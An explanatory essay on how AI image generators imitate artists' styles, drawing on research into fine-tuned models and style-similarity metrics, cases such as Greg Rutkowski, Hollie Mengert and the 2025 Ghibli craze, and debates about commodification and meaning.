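If familiarity is the reason, an imitation that the artist rejects can still be good enough for a client who knows the work less well. Porquet and colleagues call style a "boundary object", something that different groups recognise as the same thing but use for different purposes. The models were of little use to the illustrators, who need their style to develop with each new job. Clients who want a familiar look quickly and cheaply might be satisfied, as some already were with in-house copies. The researchers' main conclusion from this difference is that such software is better understood as a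 way to optimise a supply chain than as support for creativity.

This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed no clients and relied on the illustrators' accounts of what clients would accept. The sample was also small and self-selected. All four illustrators worked in New York and were aged 29 to 33. The researchers had approached seven people, but three refused, two of them because seeing a machine easily reproduce their life's work would be too confronting. The study may therefore have missed the people most inclined to find the imitations good. One of the researchers has worked as an illustrator, and the paper's stated aim is to support freelance artists.

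### A closer imitation

Fine-tuning a 2022 model on thirty pictures is a weak test of what the method can do. In *Generative Style*, Elcott and Trombley (2024) used a newer version of Stable Diffusion and far more pictures. They trained one LoRA on about 1,000 photographs by Dorothea Lange and another on more than 1,400 by Gordon Parks. Both photographers worked for the Farm Security Administration, a US government agency that documented American life in the 1930s and 1940s.

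Without the LoRA, the prompt "a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange" produced a generic Depression-era farmer. With it, the pictures had hard sunlight, deep shadows, frayed hats and flat, dusty land, none of which the prompt mentioned. Elcott and Trombley call the results nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and they printed four of them beside two photographs by Lange for readers to tell apart.

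The Parks model also regularly showed people from below, against the sky, as Parks did in many of the training photographs. He had not discussed this kind of composition in his 1948 book on portraits. When the two researchers raised the strength of the LoRA in steps of 10%, a construction worker gradually rose in the frame until the viewer was looking up at him.

This is good evidence that imitation can go beyond colour and texture. Still, the makers judged the imitations themselves, using pictures they had selected, and they do not report how readers did. Lange photographed many farmers, so a farmer is an easy subject for a Lange imitation, and nobody asked the model for a subject she would have had to approach in a new way. The model also reproduced the cream mat and brown card on which the Library of Congress keeps the prints, which were in the training pictures but are not part of Lange's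 style.

### How software scores a style

Human judges are slow and disagree, so researchers often rely on software. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built CSD, the scoring model behind the imitation thresholds described earlier. They searched the captions of web pictures for the names of artists, movements and media, which gave them about 512,000 pictures and 3,840 labels. CSD turns each picture into a list of numbers called a style descriptor. They trained it to give similar descriptors to pictures that share a label and different descriptors to pictures that don't. They also trained it to give similar descriptors to a picture and its flipped, resized or rotated copies.

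To compare two pictures, the software multiplies their descriptors entry by entry and adds up the products. For descriptors with two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. To compare a generated picture with an artist, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the descriptors of the artist's paintings and scored the picture against that average. After inspecting images for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present.

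The scores capture some real stylistic similarity. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and the researchers learned only afterwards that its developers had reportedly left his work out of the training data. In a collection of paintings by 1,119 artists, the closest match to a given painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 25.9% for Gram matrices, the measure from 2015. Many of the errors are ones a person might make, such as confusing Monet with Alfred Sisley, or Picasso with Georges Braque. All but one of the programs tested did better than thirty untrained people at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one.

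These successes are in telling artists apart, which is a different task from judging an imitation. Somepalli and colleagues define style by who made the work, which they acknowledge is a practical choice. Anything that helps identify the artist, including a favourite subject, can therefore raise the score. They tried to reduce the influence of subject matter, but it is hard to know how far they succeeded. When a prompt named only an artist, the closest real picture carried that artist's name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a dog, this fell to 4.9%. Either the generator imitates artists less well when it has to draw dogs, or the score depends partly on subject, and the figures don't show which.

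The design has two further weaknesses. A network that learns to treat an upside-down picture as unchanged in style will tend to miss some of what a painter does with composition. A score that compares pictures with an artist's average is highest for the most typical picture, so a generator that produced the same typical Monet a thousand times would score very well, although Deliège's experts would call the result a stereotype.

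Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, avoid judging single pictures. Their tool, ArtSavant, treats a style as something that recurs across a set of works, much as Schapiro did. It contains two programs, which they trained on paintings by 372 artists:

- DeepMatch guesses the artist of each picture in a set and names one only if at least half the guesses agree. It was right about 72.8% of single paintings, but it recognised 89.3% of the artists from a set of their works.
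- TagMatch labels each picture with readable descriptions, such as "broad brushwork" or "simple colors", and looks for combinations found in only one artist's work. It is less accurate, with 61.6% of artists correct on the first guess, but a judge or an artist can see what the match rests on.

Moayeri and colleagues then gave three generators simple prompts with the artists' names and found a high risk of style copying for about 20% of the artists. This figure applies only to generators from early 2024, used without fine-tuning. The test is also strict. If the software classifies an imitation Monet as a Sisley, the image doesn't count as a copy of Monet's style, even though a buyer might be happy with it.

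*StyleJudge* (2026) trained a model specifically to rate imitations and compared its scores with human ratings of 878 pairs of pictures. The correlation was 0.29 for styles the model had seen in training and 0.38 for two new ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.29 means that the scores account for only about 8% of the variation in the human ratings, but the model still did better than Gram matrices and another common measure. It ranked imitations of the same style fairly well. Much of its error came from comparisons between styles, so a score of this kind is safer for choosing the better of two Monet imitations than for deciding whether a generator imitates Monet better than it imitates Picasso.

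*Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) cites earlier work by Strafforello and colleagues in which AI models' style classifications of paintings systematically differed from the official labels. This may be partly because people dispute the style categories.

### What newer generators still get wrong

The generators of 2026 are much better at continuing a style from examples. *Thinking in Pictures* includes 130 such tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored between 90 and 92 out of 100, while FLUX.2, an openly released generator, scored 62. An AI model assigned these scores, but its scores across the whole benchmark agreed well with human ones (correlation 0.77). The researchers also note that it is easier to score well on tasks like this one, which have many acceptable answers.

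Image generators have improved, but they still stereotype artists' styles. *Beyond Starry Night* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent generators on Van Gogh and the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi, using prompts that named the artist and a scene but no period or motif. Three people checked each picture for stock features the prompt hadn't requested. For Van Gogh, these were the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, a saturated blue and yellow palette, heavy paint and cypresses. For Qi Baishi, they were generic misty backgrounds, calligraphy, and a decorative "Chinese" look in place of his brushwork. In a separate test, the researchers gave the generators descriptions of real Van Gogh paintings and used software to measure how far the results were from his actual style.

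| Generator | Distance from real Van Goghs (lower is closer) | Van Gogh images with a stock feature | Qi Baishi images with a stock feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 66.6 | 77% | 71% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 70.6 | 70% | 69% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 74.8 | 48% | 40% |
| LongCat-Image | 75.6 | 54% | 49% |
| Qwen-Image | 76.3 | 52% | 49% |
| FLUX.2 | 77.7 | 57% | 54% |

Two commercial generators came closest to Van Gogh by the automatic measure, but they also used the most stock features. Greater average similarity evidently does not eliminate stereotyping, and a single similarity score would have hidden the problem.

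The percentages probably overstate how often users would be disappointed. Heavy paint accounts for many of the cases, and someone who types "Van Gogh" with no further details may well want it. The cypresses that GPT-Image-2 added to a third of its pictures are harder to justify. Some systems that rewrite the prompt before generating also changed modern subjects to suit the style, turning a highway into a country road and giving an airport stone arches. That is a failure of imitation for someone who wants a highway in Van Gogh's style.

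Xing and colleagues also built Atelier, a system that reduces stereotyping without retraining the generator. It first identifies what in the scene must stay the same, which period of the artist's work fits, and which stock features to avoid. It then finds details from real paintings to guide the generator, checks the result for faults and generates a new image. The share of Van Gogh images with a stock feature fell to 32% with the four openly released generators, but only to 52% with the two commercial ones, which the researchers suspect have stronger built-in associations with the artist's name.

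Fifteen raters with art training ranked Atelier's pictures against those of four other systems without knowing which system had made each picture. The ten non-specialists and the five experts produced nearly identical rankings, with Atelier first, GPT-Image-2 second and FLUX.2 most often last. This is far more agreement than Deliège and colleagues found. One likely reason is that judges can rank pictures side by side without sharing a standard of what counts as good.

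### Which faults would a better model remove?

Many of the reported faults look like ordinary technical problems. Blur with sharp outlines, brushstrokes without relief and a texture halfway between grass and rocks are errors in how a finished picture looks. A better model could correct them by learning more from the same kind of evidence, as the Parks LoRA did with camera height. Stock features are harder to remove, but Atelier's results suggest that better planning can eliminate many of them.

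The illustrators also raised an objection about growth. One explained that an unfamiliar brief forces her to find something new, after which her work changes, whereas with the model "you can only reproduce what has already been done". This is too strong as a claim about software, since generators do produce pictures unlike any in their training data. But it is hard to say whether a new picture is the right one. The illustrator who doesn't draw animals had no clear idea of how she would draw a zoo. Until she does, there is no correct answer to compare a generator's picture with. Similarity to her earlier pictures is a poor guide, because a solution she would be proud of might look quite unlike them.

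A better model will not by itself overcome the limits of treating style as a set of fixed features. Researchers could get around part of the problem by training a generator on an artist's work up to a certain date and giving it the briefs the artist received afterwards. The artist, some clients and some strangers could then compare the generator's images with the artist's own without knowing which were which. None of these studies did this, and the most thorough test of 2026 generators used two dead painters, who cannot receive new commissions.

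## How does a style become a product?

An imitation that disappoints the artist can still satisfy a client, so other people can make money from the artist's style. That alone doesn't make the style a commodity. A style would be a commodity like flour if buyers could get the look without the artist, the look came out much the same each time, and a seller could charge for it and withhold it from people who didn't pay.

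The hard part of selling a style is stopping people from using it without paying, because intellectual property law does not generally protect styles. Porquet and colleagues call styles "highly volatile commodities" for this reason. Sellers have mostly charged for something that comes with the style, such as a drawing, an employee's time or access to software.

### Before image generators

Under the standard contract, an illustrator keeps the copyright in a picture and licenses it for a stated use, period and territory. A magazine that licensed a drawing for one issue would need a new agreement to print it on mugs. A client may choose an illustrator for their style, but gets one drawing and has to come back for the next. Many illustrators earn most of their income from advertising and branding, where a studio turns the client's brief into a concept and hires artists to carry it out.

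Studios often start with a moodboard, a collection of pictures that shows the client a proposed look. They usually take the pictures from the internet, often without recording who made them. When the names are missing, the client chooses a look rather than an illustrator. Porquet and colleagues argue that this teaches people to see styles as natural resources instead of the result of someone's labour. But separating a style from its maker doesn't make it a product, since each moodboard is different and the studio uses it to plan a job rather than selling it.

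A studio can save a freelancer's fee by having its own employees draw pictures with the look it wants. The employees often combine elements from several artists' work, so the pictures may not fully reproduce any one artist's style. The quality also depends on which employee draws them, and the studio can't turn an employee's skill into a product to sell to others.

Clients have also tried to get more out of the artists they do hire. Illustrators reported a rise in work-for-hire contracts, under which the client owns the copyright from the start and the artist cannot show the picture in a portfolio. Illustrators who sign these contracts can still use the same style in other jobs, but they lose their say over pictures from which someone else could learn it. That loss became more important when image generators arrived.

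Photographic filters came closer to turning a look into a product. Palmer and Sluis describe how Adobe's Lightroom software let photographers imitate the tones of old film stocks such as Kodachrome, and how Hipstamatic (2009) and Instagram (2010) brought similar effects to phone snapshots. A filter applies much the same adjustment to every picture, and a company can use it to sell an app, a camera or a phone. But these filters mostly imitated film and equipment rather than named artists, and the user still had to take the photograph.

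### An artist's name as a keyword

Users of an image generator can apply an artist's style like a photo filter, without needing a photograph, by putting the artist's name in the prompt. The best-known case is Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes in a classical style and has illustrated games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. Stable Diffusion came out in late August 2022. By mid-September, Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million of the model's images and prompts, had recorded his name about 93,000 times, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). That was less than 1% of the total, but Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each had about 2,000 uses or fewer.

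Many accounts give a much larger figure, which comes from Rutkowski himself. He told the BBC that people had used his name more than 400,000 times since September 2022. The BBC's article, *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, does not explain who counted the uses or how, or which generators the figure covers. Malevé (2024), in *Style and Revenge*, repeats the figure with "reportedly" and places all the uses in 2022. The Lexica figure is better documented, but neither number shows how many people wanted Rutkowski's style, because one person may run the same prompt dozens of times. Some users may also have copied his name from others without knowing his work. Disco Diffusion, an early generator, had offered his name as an example prompt.

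His name worked well partly because he had made his pictures easy to find. He is prolific, and many of his works were online in good quality. He had also added English descriptions for screen-reader users, which helped the model connect his name with his pictures. At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his works and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. He told the BBC that this would confuse people who were just discovering his work.

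The practice extends well beyond painters. Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* reports that the software company Kapwing counted 92,378 Midjourney prompts containing the film director Wes Anderson's name.

Users have built catalogues of such names. Palmer and Sluis describe one, the Midjourney AI Styles Library, a volunteer project that had collected more than 3,900 styles, 660 of them named after photographers. The volunteers tested each style on a range of subjects so that users could see what to expect. A catalogue like this helps to standardise styles, but the generator's output can also be generic. When Palmer and Sluis asked Midjourney for a New York park in the style of Diane Arbus, who was famous for photographing outsiders, they got attractive young women who looked like fashion models.

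Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, gave the model away and sold premium access to it through DreamStudio. Users paid the same whether they typed "Rutkowski", "Picasso" or no artist's name.

Developers controlled which artists' names worked in prompts, and artists had much less influence. Stability AI reportedly left Rutkowski's pictures out of the training data for a later version, and Porquet and colleagues note that some companies have banned living artists' names from prompts. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve's painting career, asked Stability AI by email to remove his work and said she got no reply.

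### A stranger's model of Hollie Mengert's work

In 2022, the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert learned that a stranger, Ogbogu Kalu, had made an AI model that imitated her style. Baio (2022) interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion*. Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada, hoped to make comics and had struggled to get a consistent style from Stable Diffusion. He hadn't known Mengert's work until he tried to help another Reddit user who was training a model on it. He chose 32 of her illustrations and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them for about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor. The computing cost him less than $2. He released the result for anyone to use, and users called up the style by adding "holliemengert artstyle" to a prompt.

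Mengert found this "invasive" and said she would have refused if he had asked. She couldn't have given permission for all the pictures, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. She thought the model had picked up brush textures and some colours and shapes, but not the relatable characters for which people hire her. The use of her name bothered her most, because she could have distanced herself from anything strange made by a tool without it. She suspected that the model's maker had thought of her "as more of a brand or something" than as a person.

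Kalu believed that the model was legal, that nobody can copyright a style and that the technology was inevitable. On Reddit he had argued that training a model on one living artist was morally no different from using Stable Diffusion at all, since anyone who used it was helping to destroy the existing industry. When Baio asked whether artists should have a say, Kalu hesitated, then conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

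When Kalu heard how Mengert felt, he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. He said he had used her name because he didn't want to hide her influence. Two days later he released a model trained on 40 images by another artist, James Daly III.

Renaming the file addressed part of Mengert's main complaint, but it also made her style more like a commodity, because users could no longer learn from the name whose work the file drew on. Tang and colleagues later wrote that the imitations circulated without attribution, but the original problem was nearly the reverse, since Mengert's name was attached to pictures she hadn't made. Removing her name let the style circulate without credit to her, and she had no control over how people used it under either name.

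Kalu had separated an artist's style from her by putting it in a file that could apply it to any subject. He had appropriated the style but not yet made it a commodity, because he hadn't sold it, and after releasing the file under an open licence he couldn't easily have started to.

### Who sells styles?

Many early style models were shared for free. Baio found more than 700 fine-tuned models in one public library in late 2022, and models of Disney's animated films were popular on Reddit. Google's researchers had developed the fine-tuning method, DreamBooth, but the company withheld the code for fear of misuse. An Amazon engineer published a working version 11 days after Google announced the method. Sellers could hardly charge much for a style file when someone else could make another for $2, so several start-ups instead offered to do the fine-tuning for customers who wanted pictures of themselves.

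Anyone who sees a prompt can copy it, so secrecy is the only obvious way to control it. Wilde (2023), in *Generative Imagery as Media Form and Research Field*, notes that some people who post generated pictures share their prompts while others guard them like a magic spell. People seem to want prompts mostly for the look they produce. *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, an analysis of more than 3 million prompts, found that they focus largely on surface aesthetics.

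Companies can charge for a style more easily when it is part of a service. Aftershoot, one of Palmer and Sluis's examples, invites wedding photographers to pay for "hand-crafted signature AI Styles". Of the cases here, this is the closest to selling style as a commodity, because the company offers a repeatable look, charges for it and controls access.

Most services let customers supply or create their own styles. In 2023, Midjourney introduced a "style tuner" that gave users a code for a look they had chosen, which they could reuse or send to friends. Google's Imagen 2 accepted pictures as style references. Getty, the photo agency, blocked the names of real people in its generator but planned to let companies train it on their own pictures to get a consistent brand style. The source of the pictures matters to artists because a company that trains on pictures it commissioned may have paid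 someone for them, while a user who uploads a stranger's portfolio probably hasn't.

Tests of recent generators showed that by 2026, general-purpose systems could imitate a style from an artist's name or a set of examples, without an add-on. A customer with such a system has less need for someone like Kalu to prepare a file. The company that runs it doesn't have to offer particular styles either, since it can charge for the ability to imitate whatever style the customer asks for.

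### What is being extracted, and from whom?

Roland Meyer, a media scholar in Zurich, gives the best-known account of style as a resource. In a 2023 essay that Palmer and Sluis quote, he argues that style has lost its connection with history and is now just a visual pattern "to be extracted and monetized".

*Operative Image Spaces* (Meyer, 2025) describes how museums photograph their collections and software turns each photograph into numbers that place it in an abstract space, close to similar pictures. A generated picture counts as "in the style of Klimt" because it lies near Gustav Klimt's paintings in that space. The paintings he made and the ones he might have made become equally possible variations on a pattern. Meyer writes that the art of the past "becomes a resource of styles to be mined". One of his examples is a 2023 campaign in which Vienna's tourist board used AI to turn famous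 works by Klimt, Egon Schiele and others into pictures of cats.

Meyer's *Platform Realism* also connects image generators with moodboards. Both collect the atmosphere of existing pictures for commercial use, but a moodboard puts the pictures side by side, while a generator uses patterns learned from them. A generator also produces the finished picture, which a studio with a moodboard still had to pay someone to draw.

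"Extracted" fairly describes what Kalu did with Mengert's pictures, but "monetised" needs qualifying. Meyer describes most generated images as worthless, since users throw nearly all of them away, but says that companies still benefit because they learn what users want from the discarded pictures. The money therefore comes mainly from access to the generator, with no separate charge for each style. In the Vienna campaign, the artist with a financial grievance would perhaps be a living illustrator who would otherwise have painted the cats, rather than Klimt, who died in 1918.

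Palmer and Sluis are more concerned with people who are still working. They argue that image generators turn the history of photography into a "style market", in which photographers' names work like commands in a programming language. This language is "in competition with the photographers that the models nonetheless depend on". This is a conflict of interest, although Palmer and Sluis do not measure how much work photographers have lost.

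Malevé agrees that Stable Diffusion's approach is extractive but disputes that a style belongs to one person. A style can work as an artist's brand, and a generator can hijack it. But people recognise a style only because it repeats, and similar pictures by other artists add to that repetition. The illustrator Karla Ortiz has campaigned against the use of artists' work in AI training. On Malevé's view, a generator can produce pictures "in the style of Karla Ortiz" partly because it was trained on pictures by artists who paint somewhat like her.

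Malevé criticises the class action that three artists brought against the makers of image generators. Formally, it covers anyone in the United States who owns a copyright interest in a picture used to train the generators. But the complaint describes the three as successful full-time professionals, which in Malevé's view makes them the model of an artist who deserves protection. Malevé uses the writer Gregory Sholette's term "dark matter" for the many people whose unrecognised work supports the art world. They teach, prepare canvases and sometimes make the objects that better-known artists sign. Some of them welcome image generators as a way to make pictures, as do amateurs. Malevé therefore doubts that the answer is to redraw the line between recognised artists and everyone else.

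Malevé is right that no style is the work of one person alone, but this doesn't make the individual artist's contribution dispensable. Kalu still needed 32 of Mengert's pictures to produce even a partial likeness of her style with Stable Diffusion. Thirty-two were enough because the model had already learned from an enormous number of other people's pictures.

### What the client pays, and who gets the money

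Commission fees vary widely by job, and magazines pay far less than advertisers, but almost any plausible fee is much higher than the computing cost of Kalu's model. If an illustrator charged only $100 for a picture, that would be 50 times the $2 spent on training. Ten pictures would cost $1,000, while the training would only have to be paid for once. Kalu's bill does not seem to have been unusually low, since Baio trained a model on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes for around $0.40.

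These figures leave out the unpaid time Kalu spent choosing and preparing the pictures, the computing each new image takes, and the work of picking out the good ones. Meyer says users almost always need dozens of variations to get what they want, though better generators have probably reduced this number. The $2 also excludes the two largest inputs, which were Stability AI's spending on training the original model and the years Mengert spent developing the style, partly on paid jobs for Disney and Penguin Random House.

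| How the client gets a picture | What the client pays for | Who gets the money | What the imitated or commissioned artist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed commission | A picture for a stated use, period and territory | The illustrator | A fee, and possibly another for further uses |
| Work-for-hire | A picture and its copyright | The illustrator | A fee for that job only |
| In-house imitation | An employee's time | The employee | Nothing |
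| A fine-tuned model | Computing, and someone's time | The owner of the hardware, and anyone hired to run the model | Usually nothing |
| A paid generator | Access to the service | The company that runs it | Usually nothing |

A studio that copied a freelancer's style in-house still paid another person to draw, but a client using a generator can get the look without paying anyone to do so.

### Illustrators already sold their style

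Some people find the complaint about commodification inconsistent. Illustrators cultivate a recognisable style because it helps them stand out from competitors, and clients hire them for it. On this view, illustrators turned their styles into products long ago and are now objecting to AI generators that supply them more cheaply.

But an illustrator with a popular style could sell her future work in that style. A client who wanted another picture had to hire her again, or pay someone else who could draw like her. She could turn down a job she disliked, raise her fee, or change her style. Someone with a model that imitates her work can produce new pictures in her style without her making any of these decisions. Meyer's point about the Klimts that Klimt never painted applies more strongly to a living artist, who might still have been paid to make the new pictures.

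This reply needs one correction, because successful artists have long signed and sold work made partly or wholly by assistants, as Malevé's examples show. As with their own work, artists agree to what their assistants make and share in the income, which isn't the case with a stranger's model.

In-house copying is a harder case for the reply, since studios were selling work in freelancers' styles without involving them long before image generators existed. Illustrators who object to AI models on this ground should object to in-house copying too. AI models differ in cost and scale. A studio could copy only as many styles as its employees could draw. Kalu, who lacked the drawing skills to make his own comics, released models of two artists' work within days.

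## Does a style lose its meaning when it is cut off from the work behind it?

Some critics of style imitation worry less about who gets paid than about what happens to the art. They say a generated picture keeps the look of a style but loses what made it matter. The usual example is a week in March 2025 when many people posted AI-generated pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*.

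### The Ghibli images of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT that could redraw a user's photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes a man near Aachen who did this with a photo of his cat, Mali. The result looked like Mali and also like the cats in the films of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder. The owner "fell in love" with it and thought of hanging it on the wall. OpenAI allowed such images because its rule against imitating living artists did not cover studios. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait as his profile picture.

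Elton (2025) traces the craze to a family photo that Grant Slatton, a little-known tech entrepreneur, converted on the day of the release. By that Thursday, Altman was saying that OpenAI's "GPUs are melting", meaning that demand had overloaded its processors. Users moved on from family photos to memes, and then to subjects that clashed with the style, such as the 9/11 attacks and the Kennedy assassination (UnHerd, 2025). The same week, the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a real arrest, in which a handcuffed woman weeps in front of an immigration officer. Search interest peaked within a week and had tapered off by early April (Design Observer, 2025).

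The American writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel published one of the best-known criticisms, *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* (2025), in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. It places a crowd scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months beside a version that Hoel got from ChatGPT in 30 seconds. Hoel names neither the film nor the artist, but the figure matches a story that fans often tell about *The Wind Rises* (2013), in which the animator Eiji Yamamori spent 15 months on a four-second crowd shot.

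If this is the scene, the comparison is uneven, because Yamamori had to make a whole crowd move for four seconds, or 96 frames, whereas ChatGPT produced one still picture. Hoel concedes that even the still is worse, since everyone in it moves the same way and it lacks the chaos of the original. But a user who only wants a picture with that look can now get one almost immediately.

### What Miyazaki said in 2016

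Miyazaki was talking about something more specific than AI in general when he used the phrase "an insult to life itself". During the craze, many people quoted him as having said it about AI, as 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* does.

In documentary footage from 2016, developers showed Miyazaki a computer animation of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head. One of them said that AI could produce grotesque movements that people can't imagine, and suggested using it for zombies. Miyazaki described a friend whose disability makes even a high five hard. He said that whoever made such things "has no idea what pain is", that he would never want to use the technology in his own work, and that he felt it was an insult to life itself.

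The animation did not imitate his style or anyone else's, and generators like ChatGPT's were still years away. Later in the documentary, the developers say they would like to build a machine that draws as people do, and Miyazaki remarks that humans are losing faith in themselves. He would therefore probably dislike the Ghibli pictures, but his most quoted sentence was not about them. Studio Ghibli had not commented when O'Brien and Parvini wrote their report. In the 2016 remark, Miyazaki does express an idea about meaning, that a movement on screen should come from someone who knows what it is like to have a body. Critics of style imitation make similar claims, though they disagree about where meaning comes from.

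### What might the meaning depend on?

Hoel thinks a style loses its meaning for viewers who see too many imitations of it, even if the imitations are only fairly good. He compares this to semantic satiation, in which a word repeated often enough starts to sound like noise. Viewers stop responding to what the style evokes and notice only the surface. His first Ghibli-style picture of his children delighted him, but by the third he felt "a creeping sadness". He expected to feel more distant from *Totoro*, which he watches with them at weekends, because it would "just be more Ghibli".

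Hoel's evidence is his own reaction and similar reports online. His analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a satiated word regains its meaning after a short rest. If styles recover as quickly, the damage would have ended soon after the craze did. Hoel could answer that the imitations never really stop, but then he is describing permanent overexposure, like that of a song used in too many advertisements, and needs evidence that it happens to styles. He also loves *Totoro* mostly for things other than its visual style, such as the slow scenes, the whine of the cicadas, and a threat of death that adults sense and children don't. A Ghibli-style photo of somebody's cat has none of these, so it is not obvious why such pictures would weaken their effect. The Spectator Australia makes the related point that the look merely stands for a whole worldview and a kind of storytelling.

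In *Unlimited Editions* (2025), Alex Leitch and Celia Chen of the University of Maryland argue that a style's meaning comes from how it arose, through a struggle with earlier artists' influence and with technical limits. Their main example is Impressionism. Metal paint tubes, invented in 1841, let painters take bright colours outdoors, where the light changed as they worked. Meanwhile, photography was taking over exact depiction. Loose strokes of unmixed colour helped painters record a passing effect quickly. If someone asks a generator for an airport in the style of Monet, it reproduces the brushstrokes even though it has no changing light to record.

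Leitch and Chen also argue that art has value because artists die and leave a limited number of works. They borrow the term "Bach faucet" from Kate Compton for a system that makes an endless supply of something people used to prize, and so makes it worthless. Scarcity explains a Renoir's price better than its meaning.

Their argument about struggle is more persuasive, but it applies to people as well as machines. Leitch and Chen apply it to Thomas Kinkade, an American painter who sold vaguely Impressionist scenes in great numbers, and call his work a form of style transfer. The argument might seem to apply to Ghibli too, since most of its animators draw in a house style they did not invent. The likely answer is that they still have to solve new problems within the style, such as how to make a crowd panic convincingly. On this view, a style keeps its meaning as long as somebody is still working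 something out with it. A person using a generator could in principle do that, though someone who converts a photo with a single request probably doesn't.

Writers on what copying does to art usually cite the German critic Walter Benjamin. In his 1930s essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", he wrote that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's "unique existence at the place where it happens to be". The original also has a history of owners, repairs and damage. Benjamin called the authority these give the work its aura, and argued that aura withers once photographs can bring the work to anyone. Meaning of this kind depends on a particular object and the tradition it belongs to.

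Benjamin saw a gain in reproduction as well as a loss, because it freed art from its old dependence on ritual, though people often read the essay as a lament. His argument fits the Ghibli case badly. He pointed out that it makes no sense to ask which print from a photographic negative is authentic, and the same is true of film. Nearly everyone who has seen *Totoro* has seen a copy, so ChatGPT had no aura to destroy. Leitch and Chen say that AI goes further than the technologies Benjamin discussed, since it produces endless new pictures that appear authentic. That is a real difference, but a style was never a single object in one place, so whatever it loses must be something other than aura.

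In his 1984 essay "Postmodernism, or, the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism", the American critic Fredric Jameson uses "pastiche" in a narrower sense than usual, for imitation that has lost the satirical purpose of parody. He calls it "blank parody" and "speech in a dead language". Parody works only if there is a normal way of speaking against which the parodied style sounds odd. Jameson thought modern consumer society no longer had such a norm, or much belief in unique personal styles, so artists were left recombining the styles of the past. For him, a style has meaning when it belongs to its own historical moment and someone has something to say with it.

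Many of the memes of March 2025 fit this description well, because their makers seem to have wanted the look for its own sake. The White House's picture of an arrest does not, because it used the style for a purpose. Its shock, or its joke, came from the contrast between the arrest and the gentleness that viewers associate with Ghibli. If the style had already lost its meaning, the post would have been just a drawing of an arrest. Uses like this depend on the association, although they may weaken it over time.

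### Haven't styles always lost and gained meaning?

Scott Alexander replied to Hoel in *The Colors of Her Coat*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Medieval painters made their best blue, ultramarine, from a stone mined in Afghanistan. The pigment was so expensive that they largely reserved it for the Virgin Mary's coat. Chemists later learned to make it cheaply, and now hardly anyone is moved by it. Alexander argues that recordings made Enrico Caruso's singing less moving in the same way, and that cameras did this to painted views of Paris.

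Alexander admits that these changes cost "something deep and beautiful", but cannot wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. Alexander advises paying closer attention, so that an old film or the thousandth sunset is as good as the first, but grants that this does not solve the problem for a whole society, because some people won't manage it. Alexander therefore accepts much of what Hoel describes and mainly disputes how much viewers can do about it.

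Another reply is that artists have always borrowed styles from elsewhere. Van Gogh copied Japanese woodblock prints in oils, though he had never been to Japan and knew little about what the prints meant to their first buyers. The prints acquired new meanings in Paris and helped European painters compose pictures differently. Ghibli has borrowed too, basing the town in *Kiki's Delivery Service* largely on places in Sweden. A style therefore does not lose all its meaning just because it is separated from its origins, whatever a borrower may owe to the community it came from. But Van Gogh used what he borrowed to change how he painted, and Leitch and Chen say that this kind of work gives a style its meaning.

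People also defend the Ghibli pictures as expressions of affection. Deccan Herald's *Studio Ghibli AI trend sends us back to simpler times* notes that users could as easily have chosen the Muppets or *Rick and Morty*, and suggests that they wanted the cosiness of Ghibli's world at a frantic time. This is plausible, and it means people chose the style for what it meant to them. But it doesn't answer Hoel, whose own pictures were affectionate and whose complaint is about the combined effect of millions of such pictures. There is also evidence that people feel differently about things they make with AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), in which creators rated their own work, some of it made with AI and some without, reports that using AI reduced authenticity and love.

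### Do people value a picture less when they think a machine made it?

Finally, defenders say that viewers can find meaning in a picture without knowing how it was made. The most recent large study partly supports them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test that Alexander's blog ran in 2024. The 11,123 participants were asked whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then which picture was their favourite. Of the 9,152 who had guessed the origin of their favourite, 56% had chosen an AI-generated picture.

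Most people who chose an AI-generated favourite didn't know that AI had made it. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues put the gap at 22.1 percentage points after allowing for differences between people and between pictures, and it was about the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites. Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of those thought a person had made it.

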